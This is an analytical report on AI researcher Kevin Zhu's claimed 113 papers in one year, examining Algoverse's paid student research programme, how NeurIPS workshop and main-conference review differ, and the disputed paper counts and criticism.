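# Kevin Zhu's 113 AI papers in one year: how they were produced, reviewed and criticised

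## The claim and the criticism

Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, runs Algoverse, a company that takes high school and college students through an AI research project for a fee. In late 2025 Zhu claimed to have authored 113 AI papers in a single year. Of these, 89 were due to be presented that December at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest yearly machine learning conferences. The Guardian reported on the case, and Landymore repeated both figures on the technology site Futurism in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Hany Farid, then a professor of computer science at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and argued that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them. Zhu considers the Guardian's account misleading and defends the programme.

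Such a large output is rare, but Zhu is not alone. *Prolific authors and why they're a problem*, a blog post of March 2026, used DBLP, an index of computer science publications, to count 361 authors with more than 100 papers in the previous year and five with more than 365. Zhu's case is unusual in other ways. Zhu left high school only in 2018, and many of the co-authors are Algoverse students, most of them of high school age, according to General (2026), in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, an article for the Asian American news site NextShark.

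### How AI research reaches print

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a paper "at NeurIPS", which depends on publishing practices specific to the field.

Researchers often post a finished paper first as a preprint, which means putting it online without peer review, usually on the free archive arXiv. In peer review, other researchers read and score a paper before a venue accepts it. Journals do this in most sciences, but in AI conferences do it. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, a handful of reviewers score it, and more senior reviewers decide whether to accept it. Authors then present accepted papers at the meeting, typically with a poster, and the papers go into the conference's official proceedings. Few papers go on to a journal afterwards. General repeats a caution from academics that conference citations often precede journal-level review. That caution applies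 less to AI than to other sciences, because the conference's review is normally the last that an AI paper gets.

Workshops run alongside the main conference. Each covers one topic and has its own organisers, its own reviewers and, usually, a lower bar for acceptance. In 2025, Algoverse placed eight papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers the inner workings of neural networks. For the 2026 edition, the workshop's program chairs read hundreds of abstracts themselves, rejected the most clearly incoherent ones and left the rest to reviewers, according to their account in *An analysis of AI-generated content*. The main conference's committee has no part in those decisions. Workshops can also be much less selective. The main conference accepted 24.52% of its submissions in 2025, according to *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025),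 while one workshop's *Accepted papers* page shows 188 posters from 244 submissions, or about 77%.

Workshops are useful because they let people show early work and get comments on it. A workshop paper can also grow into a conference paper, as happened with Algoverse's MiSCHiEF, a benchmark for matching images with captions. The company lists it among its NeurIPS 2025 acceptances, under a workshop on evaluating language models (the AI systems that write text and code, such as the one behind ChatGPT). In 2026 it came out in the proceedings of a European conference on language processing, according to the page *Kevin Zhu* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of that field's papers.

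People in the field know that workshop papers have less standing than main-conference papers. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide on the discussion forum LessWrong, tells newcomers that workshop papers are easier to get accepted and do less for a career. Most outsiders don't know this, and the usual phrasing doesn't make the distinction clear. A headline from UBC Computer Science (2025), the department at the University of British Columbia, counted 18 papers "in leading AI conference", and only the text underneath separated the 14 at the main conference from the other four. Algoverse therefore did not invent the habit of adding the two together, though its case differs in that UBC had 14 main-conference papers to add to.

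Many AI conferences and workshops run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website where each author has a public profile listing their papers and co-authors. Someone used Zhu's profile to count his papers.

### From a LinkedIn post to a forum thread

On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced in a post by Zhu that NeurIPS had so far accepted "60 unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. Zhu called this the company's most significant milestone and attributed the growth to deeper mentorship, tighter processes and higher standards.

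Hany Farid objected on LinkedIn in November. According to the Cairo Review's page on him, he specialises in digital forensics and image analysis, and taught at Berkeley from 2019 to 2026 before returning to Dartmouth College. Much of Zhu's output concerns language models, so Farid was writing as a senior computer scientist from a neighbouring specialty. "I can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year," Farid wrote, and said he was surprised to learn of one author who claimed to have taken part in the research and writing of more than that. The passage Landymore quotes does not name Zhu.

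The Guardian's report followed on 6 December, the day before the San Diego meeting closed. Landymore's article, which came out at about the same time, is the fullest retelling of what Farid and Zhu told the newspaper. Farid called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He also said, in the line that later accounts repeat most, "I'm fairly convinced that the whole thing, top to bottom, is just vibe coding."

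Turing Post, an AI newsletter, traces that last term to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who coined it in February 2025 for a fast, experimental way of making software. The user tells a language model in ordinary words what the program should do, runs the code it returns, and asks for changes until the program seems to work, often without reading the code closely. Applied to a research paper, the term would be a charge that a model produced the experiments, and perhaps the text, and that no one involved really checked them.

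These charges need different evidence. Someone would have to read the papers to judge whether they are a disaster, and neither Landymore nor General records how many Farid had read. The charge of vibe coding is about method, and Farid framed it as a conviction. It is also unclear how far he aimed it at Zhu. Landymore places the remark straight after Farid's verdict on Zhu's papers, whereas General attaches it to Farid's view that "the current system is a mess". Farid could make the charge about contribution from the numbers alone. That charge is also the hardest to answer by pointing to the merits of any one paper.

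In the reply to the Guardian that Landymore relays, Zhu neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written the papers. Zhu said that the teams used "standard productivity tools", such as spellcheckers and reference managers, and sometimes had a language model copy-edit or clarify their text. Vibe coding concerns code, however, and Zhu didn't say who or what wrote the programs behind the experiments. The reply isn't an admission either, since a team that used a model only to tidy its English would give the same answer.

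In January 2026 the argument widened to NeurIPS itself. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported in Fortune that a new analysis had found more than 100 hallucinated citations, meaning references that a language model had invented or garbled, in accepted NeurIPS papers. Five days later Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, put the number of affected papers at 53 or more and complained on a Columbia University statistics blog that the field took the problem lightly. Neither piece was a response to Zhu, but careless use of language models was now a documented problem among NeurIPS papers in general.

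General's NextShark article of 20 February 2026 adds little to the December story. Its quotations from Farid come from the Guardian interview, so it is not a second, independent criticism. It does add Zhu's own wording, reporting that he advertised "100+ top conference papers in the past year" on LinkedIn, along with citations by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stanford, MIT and Oxford. Academics, including Farid, cautioned in reply that a paper can collect early citations before anyone has tested its findings.

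In a thread on r/MachineLearning, Reddit's machine learning discussion board, someone drew attention to Zhu's OpenReview profile, with its 158 publications and 468 co-authors. pickuma, in *Algoverse AI Research*, a post on a site for software developers, dates the thread to late 2025, but copies of it elsewhere date from May and June 2026. The thread must be older than pickuma's post, which was online by 19 May 2026, but it is unclear whether it came before or after the Guardian's report. pickuma reports that the community calls Algoverse a "paper mill", a business that produces papers so that customers can have their names on them, and describes the complaint as being about selling authorship as a credential. The post summarises what mostly anonymous commenters wrote and includes no reply from Zhu.

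Zhu did reply at some length on LessWrong, in the comments under the *Roadmap* guide. The guide mentions a fellowship that OpenAI announced in April 2026, so the exchange probably dates from that month or later. A commenter had called Algoverse "pay-to-play" and linked to the Guardian. Zhu, writing as the company's founder, answered that the tuition ($3,325 for a 12-week online course, by Landymore's account) pays for mentorship, advising and computing power, and that the programme opens research to students without the right school or connections. Zhu called the newspaper's narrative misleading, arguing that Algoverse's papers are "a rounding error" in the field's growth and faced the same bar for acceptance as everyone else's, and offered to explain further. The comment did not address Farid's charges of vibe coding or impossible authorship.

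### What the different counts measure

At least five paper counts are in circulation. They cover different periods, venues and authors, but writers on both sides have treated them as measures of the same thing. The last row of the table comes from DBLP's *Kevin Zhu* page, which lists preprints and published papers under that name.

| Count | What it covers | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 papers | Zhu's papers at all venues in one year | December 2025 | Zhu's claim, which Landymore and General relay without a list |
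| 89 papers | The share of the 113 at NeurIPS 2025 | December 2025 | Press figure; open to checking against the workshops' programmes |
| 60 "unique papers" | NeurIPS 2025 acceptances of Algoverse's students up to that point | 27 October 2025 | Company claim; Algoverse gives a list of titles |
| 158 publications, 468 co-authors | Everything on Zhu's OpenReview profile, from all years | Late 2025 to May 2026 | Public record, as pickuma reports it |
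| 69 preprints | arXiv papers of 2025 by any Kevin Zhu | Index as of 2026 | Public record in DBLP, some namesakes included |

Algoverse's figure of 60 is the easiest to check, because the titles are listed directly below it. The list has 63 entries, but nine titles appear twice, each under two different workshops, which leaves 54 distinct papers. The company described the list as ongoing, so it may have lagged behind the announcement, and a gap of six matters little. The double entries matter more, because if the count of 89 was of workshop slots, the number of separate papers is lower. Neither Landymore nor General explains which was counted.

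The 60 and the 89 also cover different sets of papers, the first those produced by Algoverse's students and the second those with Zhu's name on them. Algoverse's list credits only the students. A LessWrong commenter who had looked at the company's rules pointed out that naming Zhu as an author is optional, which would mean that Zhu's total leaves out some of the programme's papers. The same commenter went through one NeurIPS 2025 workshop, found Zhu on 10 of its 223 papers, or 4.5%, and asked how that could be a rounding error. The question is fair for that workshop, but the figure doesn't refute what Zhu wrote about the field as a whole.

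DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science, provides a rough check on the figure of 113. It lists 69 arXiv preprints from 2025 under Zhu's name, compared with 25 from 2024. At least three of the 69, on robot swarms and on making AI programs run faster, appear to be by other people named Kevin Zhu. That leaves more than 60, which is a minimum, because researchers don't have to post workshop papers on arXiv and several titles on Algoverse's list are not among the 69. The exact figure of 113 is therefore unconfirmed, but the DBLP records show that Zhu's name went on dozens of AI papers in 2025, more than one a week.

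The 158 is the most misused of the five figures. It is a running total over several years, but pickuma compares it with the 10 to 20 papers that a prolific senior researcher publishes in one year. The comparison should use the one-year figure of 113, which is still about six to eleven times as many. An OpenReview total may also include the same work twice if the authors sent it to two workshops.

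For the papers on Algoverse's October 2025 list, "at NeurIPS" means at a NeurIPS workshop. The list puts every title under one of 24 workshop headings and has no heading for the main conference. A year earlier, Algoverse (2024) said explicitly that six teams had got into "various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops". In its 2025 announcement, Algoverse described papers as "accepted to NeurIPS 2025", called the conference the most prestigious in the field, and used the word "workshop" only once, in a heading. Zhu's phrase on LinkedIn, "top conference papers", is a greater exaggeration, although it is true of a few, because Zhu also has papers in the main proceedings of language-processing conferences. On the critics' side, Landymore also confuses the workshops with the main conference, blaming "people like Zhu" for the more than 21,500 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025. As Khuong and colleagues present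 it, that number covers only the main conference.

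## How Algoverse's programme produces papers

Many of Zhu's papers come from a course run by Algoverse, which groups students into small teams and expects each team to submit a paper to an AI conference or workshop. Algoverse runs many teams at once, and Zhu can be listed as an author on each team's paper, so Zhu's total can rise with enrolment regardless of how much Zhu contributes to each paper.

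### From application to submission

According to Borderless, an online directory of student programmes, applicants submit their academic background, short essays on their research interests and a résumé through a form that takes about five minutes. Borderless also lists the programming language Python as a requirement. High school students, undergraduates and working professionals from any country can apply. They don't need research experience, and several alumni on the company's page for Algoverse's *AI Research Program* recall starting with no knowledge of AI. The page gives no admission rate, so it is unclear how selective the company is with applicants.

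Each student joins a team of three or four with its own mentor. The course runs online for 12 weeks, with two meetings a week and optional office hours, and students can expect to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on it. The mentor helps at every stage. The team first reviews earlier papers to find an open question and settles on an idea. It then writes the code, trains or tests a model, drafts the manuscript and submits it. After the 12 weeks, students can still ask mentors questions on Slack when the mentors are available.

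Two alumni describe a project that went through these stages. Their team read several papers closely and found few lightweight fixes for the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which language models overlook information in the middle of a long text. The students tried inserting pause markers into the text, hoping the model would spread its attention more evenly. Their paper got into the 2025 student workshop of NAACL, a conference on language processing.

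Algoverse charges $3,325 per student, including computing costs, and offers scholarships to "exceptional applicants" who can't afford the fee.

| Per team, over 12 weeks | Three students | Four students |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at 5 per student per week | 180 | 240 |
| Hours at 10 per student per week | 360 | 480 |
| Fees without scholarships | $9,975 | $13,300 |

Those hours include lectures. In the spring 2026 sessions, each student has a 90-minute lecture every Sunday, or 18 hours over the course. That leaves a team 126 to 408 hours for everything else, roughly three to ten weeks of full-time work by one person. Team members are often learning the subject as they work.

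The choice of topics probably makes this schedule possible. Many titles on the company's October 2025 list describe a new test for existing language models, a way of prompting them or a small change to how they run. A team can do such projects without building a large model, recruiting human subjects or setting up a laboratory.

It is harder to tell how much of the work the mentors do. Algoverse names nine people as its team, including researchers at Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, an assistant professor and several doctoral researchers. It evidently has other mentors, since one alumnus thanks a mentor who is not among the nine. Algoverse advertises close collaboration between mentor and team but doesn't say how many hours this involves. Student Research Accelerator's *Research Mentor* (2025), a job advert from another programme that guides students towards a publication, specifies 33 hours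 of a mentor's time, 22 on video calls and 11 by email. Those hours are spread over 8 to 12 months, compared with about three months for an Algoverse team.

The company also starts new cohorts before earlier ones have finished. For 2026 it scheduled three spring sessions and four summer sessions, the first beginning on 18 January and the last ending on 4 October. All four summer sessions overlap between mid-July and mid-August. The papers therefore don't depend on one annual class, and they have kept appearing since the controversy. EACL's *Student Research Workshop (SRW) Accepted Papers*, a 2026 list from a European language-processing conference, includes at least two more papers with Zhu as a co-author. He is the fifth author on both, followed by one or two others.

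### Success rates and the growth to 60 papers

Algoverse reports that 15 of its 22 teams in autumn 2024 had a paper accepted (68%), and 14 of 20 that winter (70%). In late 2025, after Algoverse had announced its 60 NeurIPS papers, its home page still listed its spring and summer 2025 results as pending. Borderless gives a later range of 68–73%.

On its home page, Algoverse calls its results "comparable" to those of established research institutions, whose acceptance rates at top conferences it puts at 30–50%. But its figure is a share of teams, while a conference's acceptance rate is a share of submissions, and a team rejected by one venue can try another. If each submission had a 45% chance and the decisions were independent, a team that submitted to two venues would get at least one acceptance about 70% of the time (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70). With three submissions, a 33% chance for each would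 give the same result. Algoverse doesn't report how many attempts its teams made, but the double entries on the October list show that some papers went to more than one venue. Algoverse is also comparing mostly workshop papers with conference submissions, and conferences' main programmes are usually harder to get into.

The success rates do allow a rough estimate of how many teams stood behind the 60 NeurIPS papers. Dividing 60 by 0.70 gives 86 teams, and dividing by 0.68 gives 88. This assumes that:

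- each team produced one paper and aimed it at NeurIPS;
- the 2025 teams succeeded as often as those of late 2024;
- the company's figure of 60 is right.

None of these is certain. Using the 54 distinct titles on the list lowers the estimate to between 77 and 79 teams. It should fall a little further because at least one pair of students wrote two of the papers, but teams that submitted only to other conferences would add to the total. About 80 teams is a reasonable guess, roughly four times the 20 or so in each of the two earlier cohorts.

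Eighty teams of three or four students would have 240 to 320 students. If all of them paid in full, their fees would total about $800,000 to $1.06 million. That is the maximum from those teams, since scholarships would reduce it, and the company also has to pay for mentors and computing before it makes a profit.

Growth in the number of teams probably explains most of the rise from seven NeurIPS papers in 2024 to 60 in 2025. The improvements Zhu credited may have helped, but about 70% of teams were already succeeding in late 2024, so even a perfect success rate would have raised output by less than half. To reach 60 papers, the company must have had many more teams, produced more papers per team or sent a larger share of its papers to NeurIPS.

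The last of these is also plausible, because Algoverse's papers went to other conferences besides NeurIPS. In March 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced 16 papers at NAACL, 13 in the student workshop and three in other workshops. On the same day, Algoverse (2025) announced five papers at workshops of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Two papers appear in both announcements, so there were 19 papers in all. One of those two, a test of how language models handle different dialects of English, later got into a third venue, a companion volume to the proceedings of the language-processing conference EMNLP. A single student project can therefore appear several times in a list of acceptances.

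The October count was also not final. Borderless later put the number of students with NeurIPS acceptances at 311, up from 230 in the announcement. At the October ratio of students to papers, 311 students would mean about 81 papers, fairly close to the 89 that press reports gave for Zhu. However, Borderless doesn't specify a year, and if its figure includes students from 2024, the estimate for 2025 drops to about 75.

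### What students get for the fee

Algoverse openly sells a credential as well as a chance to learn research. On its home page, it invites students to "publish your own professional research to top AI conferences". On its company page, it promises to improve students' "prospects for admission to top universities" and their careers in technology. According to the October announcement, the previous year's authors had gone on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

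Alumni mention both publishing and learning. One undergraduate wrote that "the focus of the program is gaining an authorship & research paper", but found more career value in talking to the staff. Others describe learning to train models, read papers and work with strangers. A first-year student at the University of Waterloo said that having research on a résumé made it much easier to get internship interviews. Algoverse chose these testimonials, so they show what some satisfied customers valued, not what a typical student gets.

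The admissions results are weaker evidence. Algoverse reports in one success story that two of four co-authors got into Stanford after presenting at a NeurIPS workshop. According to a footnote, one of the others already had a college place and the other lived in Germany. Students who seek out a research course at 16 are likely to have strong applications anyway, and the company offers no comparison with similar students who didn't take part. One alumnus won a $25,000 scholarship for research done in the programme, according to Algoverse, in a competition with 20 winners and more than 1,200 applicants. The scholarship is better evidence that outsiders valued the work, though it is also a single case.

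Algoverse operates in a market that was already large in 2023, when ProPublica and The Chronicle of Higher Education investigated it. They found at least 20 online research programmes for high school students, with most families paying between $2,500 and $10,000. The pandemic had helped the business by making online teaching normal and in-person research harder to arrange. The papers ranged from serious work to dubious ones that seemed to be accepted mainly because parents would pay. Admissions staff checked that a paper existed but often couldn't judge how good it was.

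More recent accounts disagree about whether admissions readers can tell real research from a performance of it. The admissions consultancy InGenius Prep argues in *The Pre-College ROI Project, Issue 2* that research is among the most valuable things an applicant can show and among the most heavily commercialised. It concedes that the difference can be hard to see from the outside, but thinks that admissions readers usually see it. In *Is That High School Research Paper Authentic* (2025), Pioneer Academics, which runs a competing paid programme, still treats telling the two apart as an unsolved problem for colleges. Speakers at a panel that Pioneer Academics summarised agreed that the value lies in the process of research and not in a quick publication.

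All of these companies sell services to applicants, so their views are weak evidence about what admissions offices do. Still, having a paper seems to distinguish an applicant less than it once did. Pioneer, citing another company's article, says that 45% of Caltech's class entering in 2023 had submitted documentation of earlier research. Polygence, a large paid programme, says that only a handful of selective journals for high school students existed when it started in 2019. By 2026 it was describing a case in which a detector flagged large parts of a student's submission as AI-generated, and joking about bots that reject papers written by other bots.

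Unlike many papers in this market, Algoverse's are judged by the organisers of workshops it doesn't own. A columnist in Inside Higher Ed who works in admissions objected that some student journals had editors who were also mentoring the students they published. Acceptance by a workshop therefore has more independent value than acceptance by a journal that depends on student fees. The credential may also be easier to overrate, because an admissions officer who looks up NeurIPS may mistake a workshop paper for a main-conference one.

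### The argument about access

The longest exchange about whether the programme is fair was in the comments under the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. The commenter who called Algoverse "pay-to-play" described the offer as about $3,000 for a roughly 70% chance of a NeurIPS workshop paper, and thought it looked like the college admissions industry "extending into research credentials". That description of the odds is slightly wrong, because Algoverse's 2024 success rates cover acceptances at any of its venues, not only NeurIPS.

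Zhu answered that master's students also pay for teaching and supervision, though on a larger scale. Zhu argued that many students can't realistically get into a university laboratory because they are still at school, attend a less prestigious university or face heavy competition for places at their own. At Berkeley, Zhu recalled, the few research openings had gone disproportionately to students from wealthy backgrounds, often from well-known private schools. Zhu said Algoverse had given scholarships and helped talented students from countries such as Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. Zhu admitted not knowing how best to measure the effect across all income levels, but was confident that a significant number of the least privileged had benefited.

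At least one alumnus supports that case, a community college student who credits the research with helping to secure a transfer to Berkeley. But the comparison with a master's answers only part of the objection. Charging for teaching is ordinary, but the critics mind that about two times in three the teaching leads to a publication, which students can use to compete with people who couldn't pay. The columnist in Inside Higher Ed likewise wrote that paid publishing in general benefits those who can afford it. Enough scholarships would answer this objection, but Algoverse's programme page doesn't give their number or size.

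Zhu also described the price as "a fraction of other research programs", naming Veritas AI as an example. That may be true of the expensive ones, but others charge about the same:

- **MedSchoolCoach.** In MedSchoolCoach's *50+ Research Programs to Turbo-Charge Your College Application*, the company prices its own ten-week programme at $3,000, or $4,000 with help towards journal publication.
- **Stony Brook University.** Stony Brook Medicine's *CSIRE 2026 Application* lists a fee of $3,900 for six weeks of full-time research in summer 2026, with computing resources included.
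- **Carnegie Mellon University.** Carnegie Mellon's *AI Scholars* is free to the students it selects, but it lasts four weeks, takes place on campus and admits only those about to enter their last year of high school.

Algoverse is therefore fairly typical of this market, and cheaper than some programmes. It is still a large expense for many families, and free places elsewhere are limited. SPAR, a free online research fellowship in AI safety, accepted about 20% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to the *Roadmap* guide. An applicant SPAR rejects might reasonably see Algoverse as the only way into AI research.

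"Pay-to-play" is fair in the sense that most students pay to take part. They don't buy acceptance, because the workshops decide which papers to accept, and nearly a third of the teams in late 2024 had none accepted. Whether the harsher term "paper mill", which pickuma reports from online discussions, is fair depends on whether students do the research that carries their names. According to Algoverse's description of the course, students do this research with help.

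Zhu agreed that the quality of AI venues is a real problem across the field, and wrote that workshops and conferences would be welcome to raise their standards. Another commenter asked whether it was awkward to agree that something needs fixing "while turning it into a business". Zhu's position is consistent, since a company can follow the current rules and still favour stricter ones. But the programme benefits from venues that beginners can get into after three months, and stricter standards would probably lower its advertised success rate.

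### The free AI Safety Fellowship

Some of the argument on LessWrong arose because the commenter was criticising Algoverse's paid course, while the guide had recommended its AI Safety Fellowship, which began in the winter of 2025–26. The guide's author lists it among part-time online fellowships for aspiring AI safety researchers, and included it because it is free to participants, like the other programmes on the list. The author shared the commenter's unease about the paid course, but the commenter replied that doubts about one programme should extend to the whole provider.

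The two programmes also overlap in subject. Zhu wrote that much of the paid course's research relates to AI safety, because many students arrive with a general interest in AI and staff can often steer them towards topics such as testing models or studying their inner workings. Zhu also counted this as a benefit of the paid programme.

It is less clear who pays for the free fellowship. Zhu mentioned only "philanthropic organizations". The guide's author named Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, but gave no supporting document. The sceptical commenter searched the funder's website and Google for a record of the grant and found none. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* offers money for projects that help people develop skills and careers in the field. A training fellowship would fit that description, but the notice doesn't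 mention Algoverse, so the grant remains unconfirmed. If it exists, it would show that a major funder was willing to support the fellowship, but not that it had endorsed the paid course or its papers.

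## What acceptance at a NeurIPS workshop means

NeurIPS workshops are less selective than the main conference, decide much faster and rarely publish papers formally. Papers usually get about three reviews in both cases.

### The main-conference route

Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers received their papers on 29 May and had five weeks to review them. In late July, authors had a week to reply. The reviewers then spent a week discussing the papers with the authors and another with the area chair, a more senior researcher who handles a batch of papers. Authors got the decision on 18 September, 16 weeks after reviewing began.

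Neither reviewers nor area chairs see the authors' names. Reviewers mark each paper from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give it an overall score from 1 to 6. An overall score of 4 means the paper is technically solid and has more reasons to accept it than to reject it, and a 6 means it is flawless and has groundbreaking impact. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, where a 2 means they think they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

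The area chair recommends a decision, senior area chairs help with borderline cases, and the programme chairs have the final say. For the 21,575 submissions of 2025, the conference had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (about 13 papers each) and 199 senior area chairs, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The programme chairs accepted some papers that an area chair had defended against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated ones in which an area chair had found a serious problem.

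The programme chairs acknowledged that many area chairs were new to the job and had nominated themselves. They also said that some popular topics were so new that even experienced reviewers struggled with them. Some reviewers, they said, raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

NeurIPS also doesn't let authors upload a revised paper until after acceptance, or add or remove a co-author after the abstract deadline. They can't have the same work under review at another archival venue, meaning one that formally publishes its papers. NeurIPS makes the reviews of accepted papers public, so anyone can read the reviewers' objections.

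### The workshop route

Researchers apply to NeurIPS to run workshops, and most are rejected. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 of 454 valid proposals, or about 22%. This rate measures competition among organisers, although it is similar to the main conference's acceptance rate for papers. Each chosen workshop then issues its own call for papers and can accept most submissions.

The organisers have about a month to judge those papers. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou suggested a submission deadline of 22 August and required organisers to notify authors by 22 September. Some workshops allowed less time. One on the foundations of reasoning in language models took submissions until 8 September, according to its *Call for papers*, which left two weeks to find reviewers, read the papers and decide. Algoverse probably had four papers there,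 because its October list has four titles about reasoning under a heading with the workshop's initials. Such a schedule leaves little time for the replies and discussions that take three weeks at the main conference.

Under the guidance, organisers should recruit enough people for each paper to get three reviews and for nobody to review more than three papers. Area chairs aren't required, so the organisers can decide from the reviews alone. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anyone who had written a paper on the subject to review for it. Such reviewers may have little experience, but they know the topic, which the main conference can't always guarantee.

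Rules on conflicts of interest have become stricter since then. In 2025, organisers had to, at a minimum, stay out of decisions on papers from their own institution. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) also bars organisers, and people with personal ties to them such as their doctoral students, from submitting to the workshop.

Workshop papers don't enter the NeurIPS proceedings. For 2026, Zamzmi and colleagues made all of them non-archival, meaning they don't count as formally published, and let organisers decide whether to post accepted papers online. In 2025, each workshop announced its own policy. UniReps, a workshop on how neural networks represent information, published full papers of up to nine pages in its own volume and left extended abstracts of up to four pages unpublished, according to its *Call For Papers*. Algoverse lists two papers at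 this workshop without giving their track, so one or both may have been formally published.

Researchers can keep revising a non-archival paper and later submit it to a conference, including NeurIPS itself. Neither year's guidance has a rule about changing the list of authors. Algoverse lists one paper with 11 student authors at one workshop and 10 at another. This may be a clerical error, but the main conference did not allow such a change after the abstract deadline.

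### How selective the workshops are

Figures are available for three workshops that seem to be on Algoverse's list: the workshop on evaluating language models, UniReps and the Workshop on Efficient Reasoning. Algoverse lists seven papers at the first. It lists another seven under "Entity Reasoning", which is probably the Workshop on Efficient Reasoning, since several of the papers are about making language models reason more efficiently.

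| Venue in 2025 | Submissions | Reviews per paper | Papers per reviewer | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main conference | 21,575 | 3 or more | At least 3.2 | 24.5% |
| Workshop on evaluating language models | 244 | No figure | No figure | 77–79% |
| UniReps | 205 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 58–68% |
| Workshop on Efficient Reasoning | 275 | 3.0 | 2.5 | No figure |

Workshop papers got nearly as many reviews as main conference papers, and workshop reviewers had fewer papers each, but the workshops accepted a much larger share of submissions. The ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about what to count. The workshop on evaluating language models announced 188 posters and five talks. It accepted 77% of submissions if the talks were among the posters, as is usual, and 79% if they were extra. None of the five talks was by an Algoverse team. UniReps accepted 30 full papers and 88 extended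 abstracts, or 58% of its submissions. Including seven blog posts and 15 posters of papers already accepted by conferences raises the rate to 68%.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of difficulty unless the submissions are of similar quality, and here they probably aren't. Workshop deadlines fell before the main conference announced its decisions on 18 September, and some workshops, including the one on mechanistic interpretability, welcomed papers still under review there. Workshops therefore received some serious work. But a paper accepted by the main conference isn't supposed to appear at a workshop too, so some of the best submissions may later have been withdrawn. The remaining papers were mostly ones that the main conference had rejected or that had never been submitted to it.

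Zhu argued on LessWrong that Algoverse's papers had faced the same bar as everyone else's. That is probably true within each workshop, since nothing suggests that organisers treated the company's papers differently, but it doesn't mean the bar was high. Algoverse's reported success rates of 68% and 70% in late 2024 are slightly below 77%. The comparison is rough because those rates count teams and cover other venues, but the rates don't show that Algoverse's papers did better than the average workshop submission.

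### The case for a low bar

Workshops accept many papers on purpose. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as informal places to discuss "work in progress and future directions", and ask organisers to discourage presentations of finished work. UniReps invited early results, negative findings and opinion pieces for its short track. Negative findings can save other researchers from repeating a failed experiment, but they may be harder to get accepted at the main conference, because its scoring scale ties a clear "accept" to impact.

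Accepting a weak paper also does less harm at a workshop, where its poster takes up some space in a room for an afternoon. If organisers turn away a rough but promising idea, its author loses comments that might have improved it, and those can come from a well-qualified audience. The 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the one on efficient reasoning drew more than 1,000. Few students could find that many people interested in their topic at their own university.

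Beginners, including Algoverse's students, therefore have good reason to submit to workshops. But an acceptance is not much of a distinction, because organisers set a low standard so that unfinished work can get in.

Six entries on Algoverse's list carry the label "spotlight" or "oral", which workshop organisers give to papers they want to highlight. They belong to four papers, three of which appear on the list twice. At least one set of organisers thought each of these four papers stood out among those accepted, which is better evidence of quality than acceptance alone.

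### One paper, two acceptances

Nine of the 54 papers on the list got into two workshops. NeurIPS guidance bars work already published at a machine learning conference, but it has no rule against sending an unpublished paper to two workshops at once. At least one 2026 workshop explicitly lets authors submit elsewhere at the same time.

Submitting a paper to two workshops improves its chance of acceptance. If it has a 77% chance at each and the decisions are independent, the chance that both reject it is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 95%. The chance that both accept it is 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59%. Two submissions to the main conference, at its acceptance rate of 24.5%, would give a 43% chance of at least one acceptance, and they would have to be a year apart.

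The figure of 95% is too high for real papers, because a paper that one workshop rejects is more likely than average to be rejected by the next. If 60% of papers had a 95% chance at each workshop and the other 40% had a 50% chance, the average would still be 77%, but about 90% of papers would be accepted within two tries. The weaker papers would gain most from the second try, going from 50% to 75%. If reviewers everywhere agreed perfectly, the figure would stay at 77% after a second try.

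Double acceptances could also explain some, but not all, of the difference between the 89 NeurIPS papers the press reported for Zhu and the 60 Algoverse had announced. The list has 63 entries for 54 papers. At that rate, 60 papers would yield 70 acceptances, which accounts for 10 of the difference of 29. For 60 papers to yield 89 acceptances, almost half of them would have had to get into two workshops.

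Papers that Algoverse added after October probably account for much of the rest. At the list's rate of doubling, 89 acceptances would come from about 76 papers, which fits the estimate of 75 to 81 based on the company's later student numbers. So many late additions would be a little odd, because workshops had to answer authors by 22 September. But five weeks after that deadline, Algoverse wrote that more decisions were still to come. Some workshops may have missed the deadline, or the company may have been slow to collect results from so many teams.

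### What main-conference review misses

The main conference is much more selective, but its decisions also depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers in 2021.

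The committees' disagreement was modest only because both rejected most papers. Out of every 100 papers, each committee accepted about 23, and only about 11 of those were the same, so the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. The result in 2014 was similar. Committees choosing at random would have rejected more than three-quarters of each other's choices, so the reviewers did much better than chance, but a good paper could still easily be rejected.

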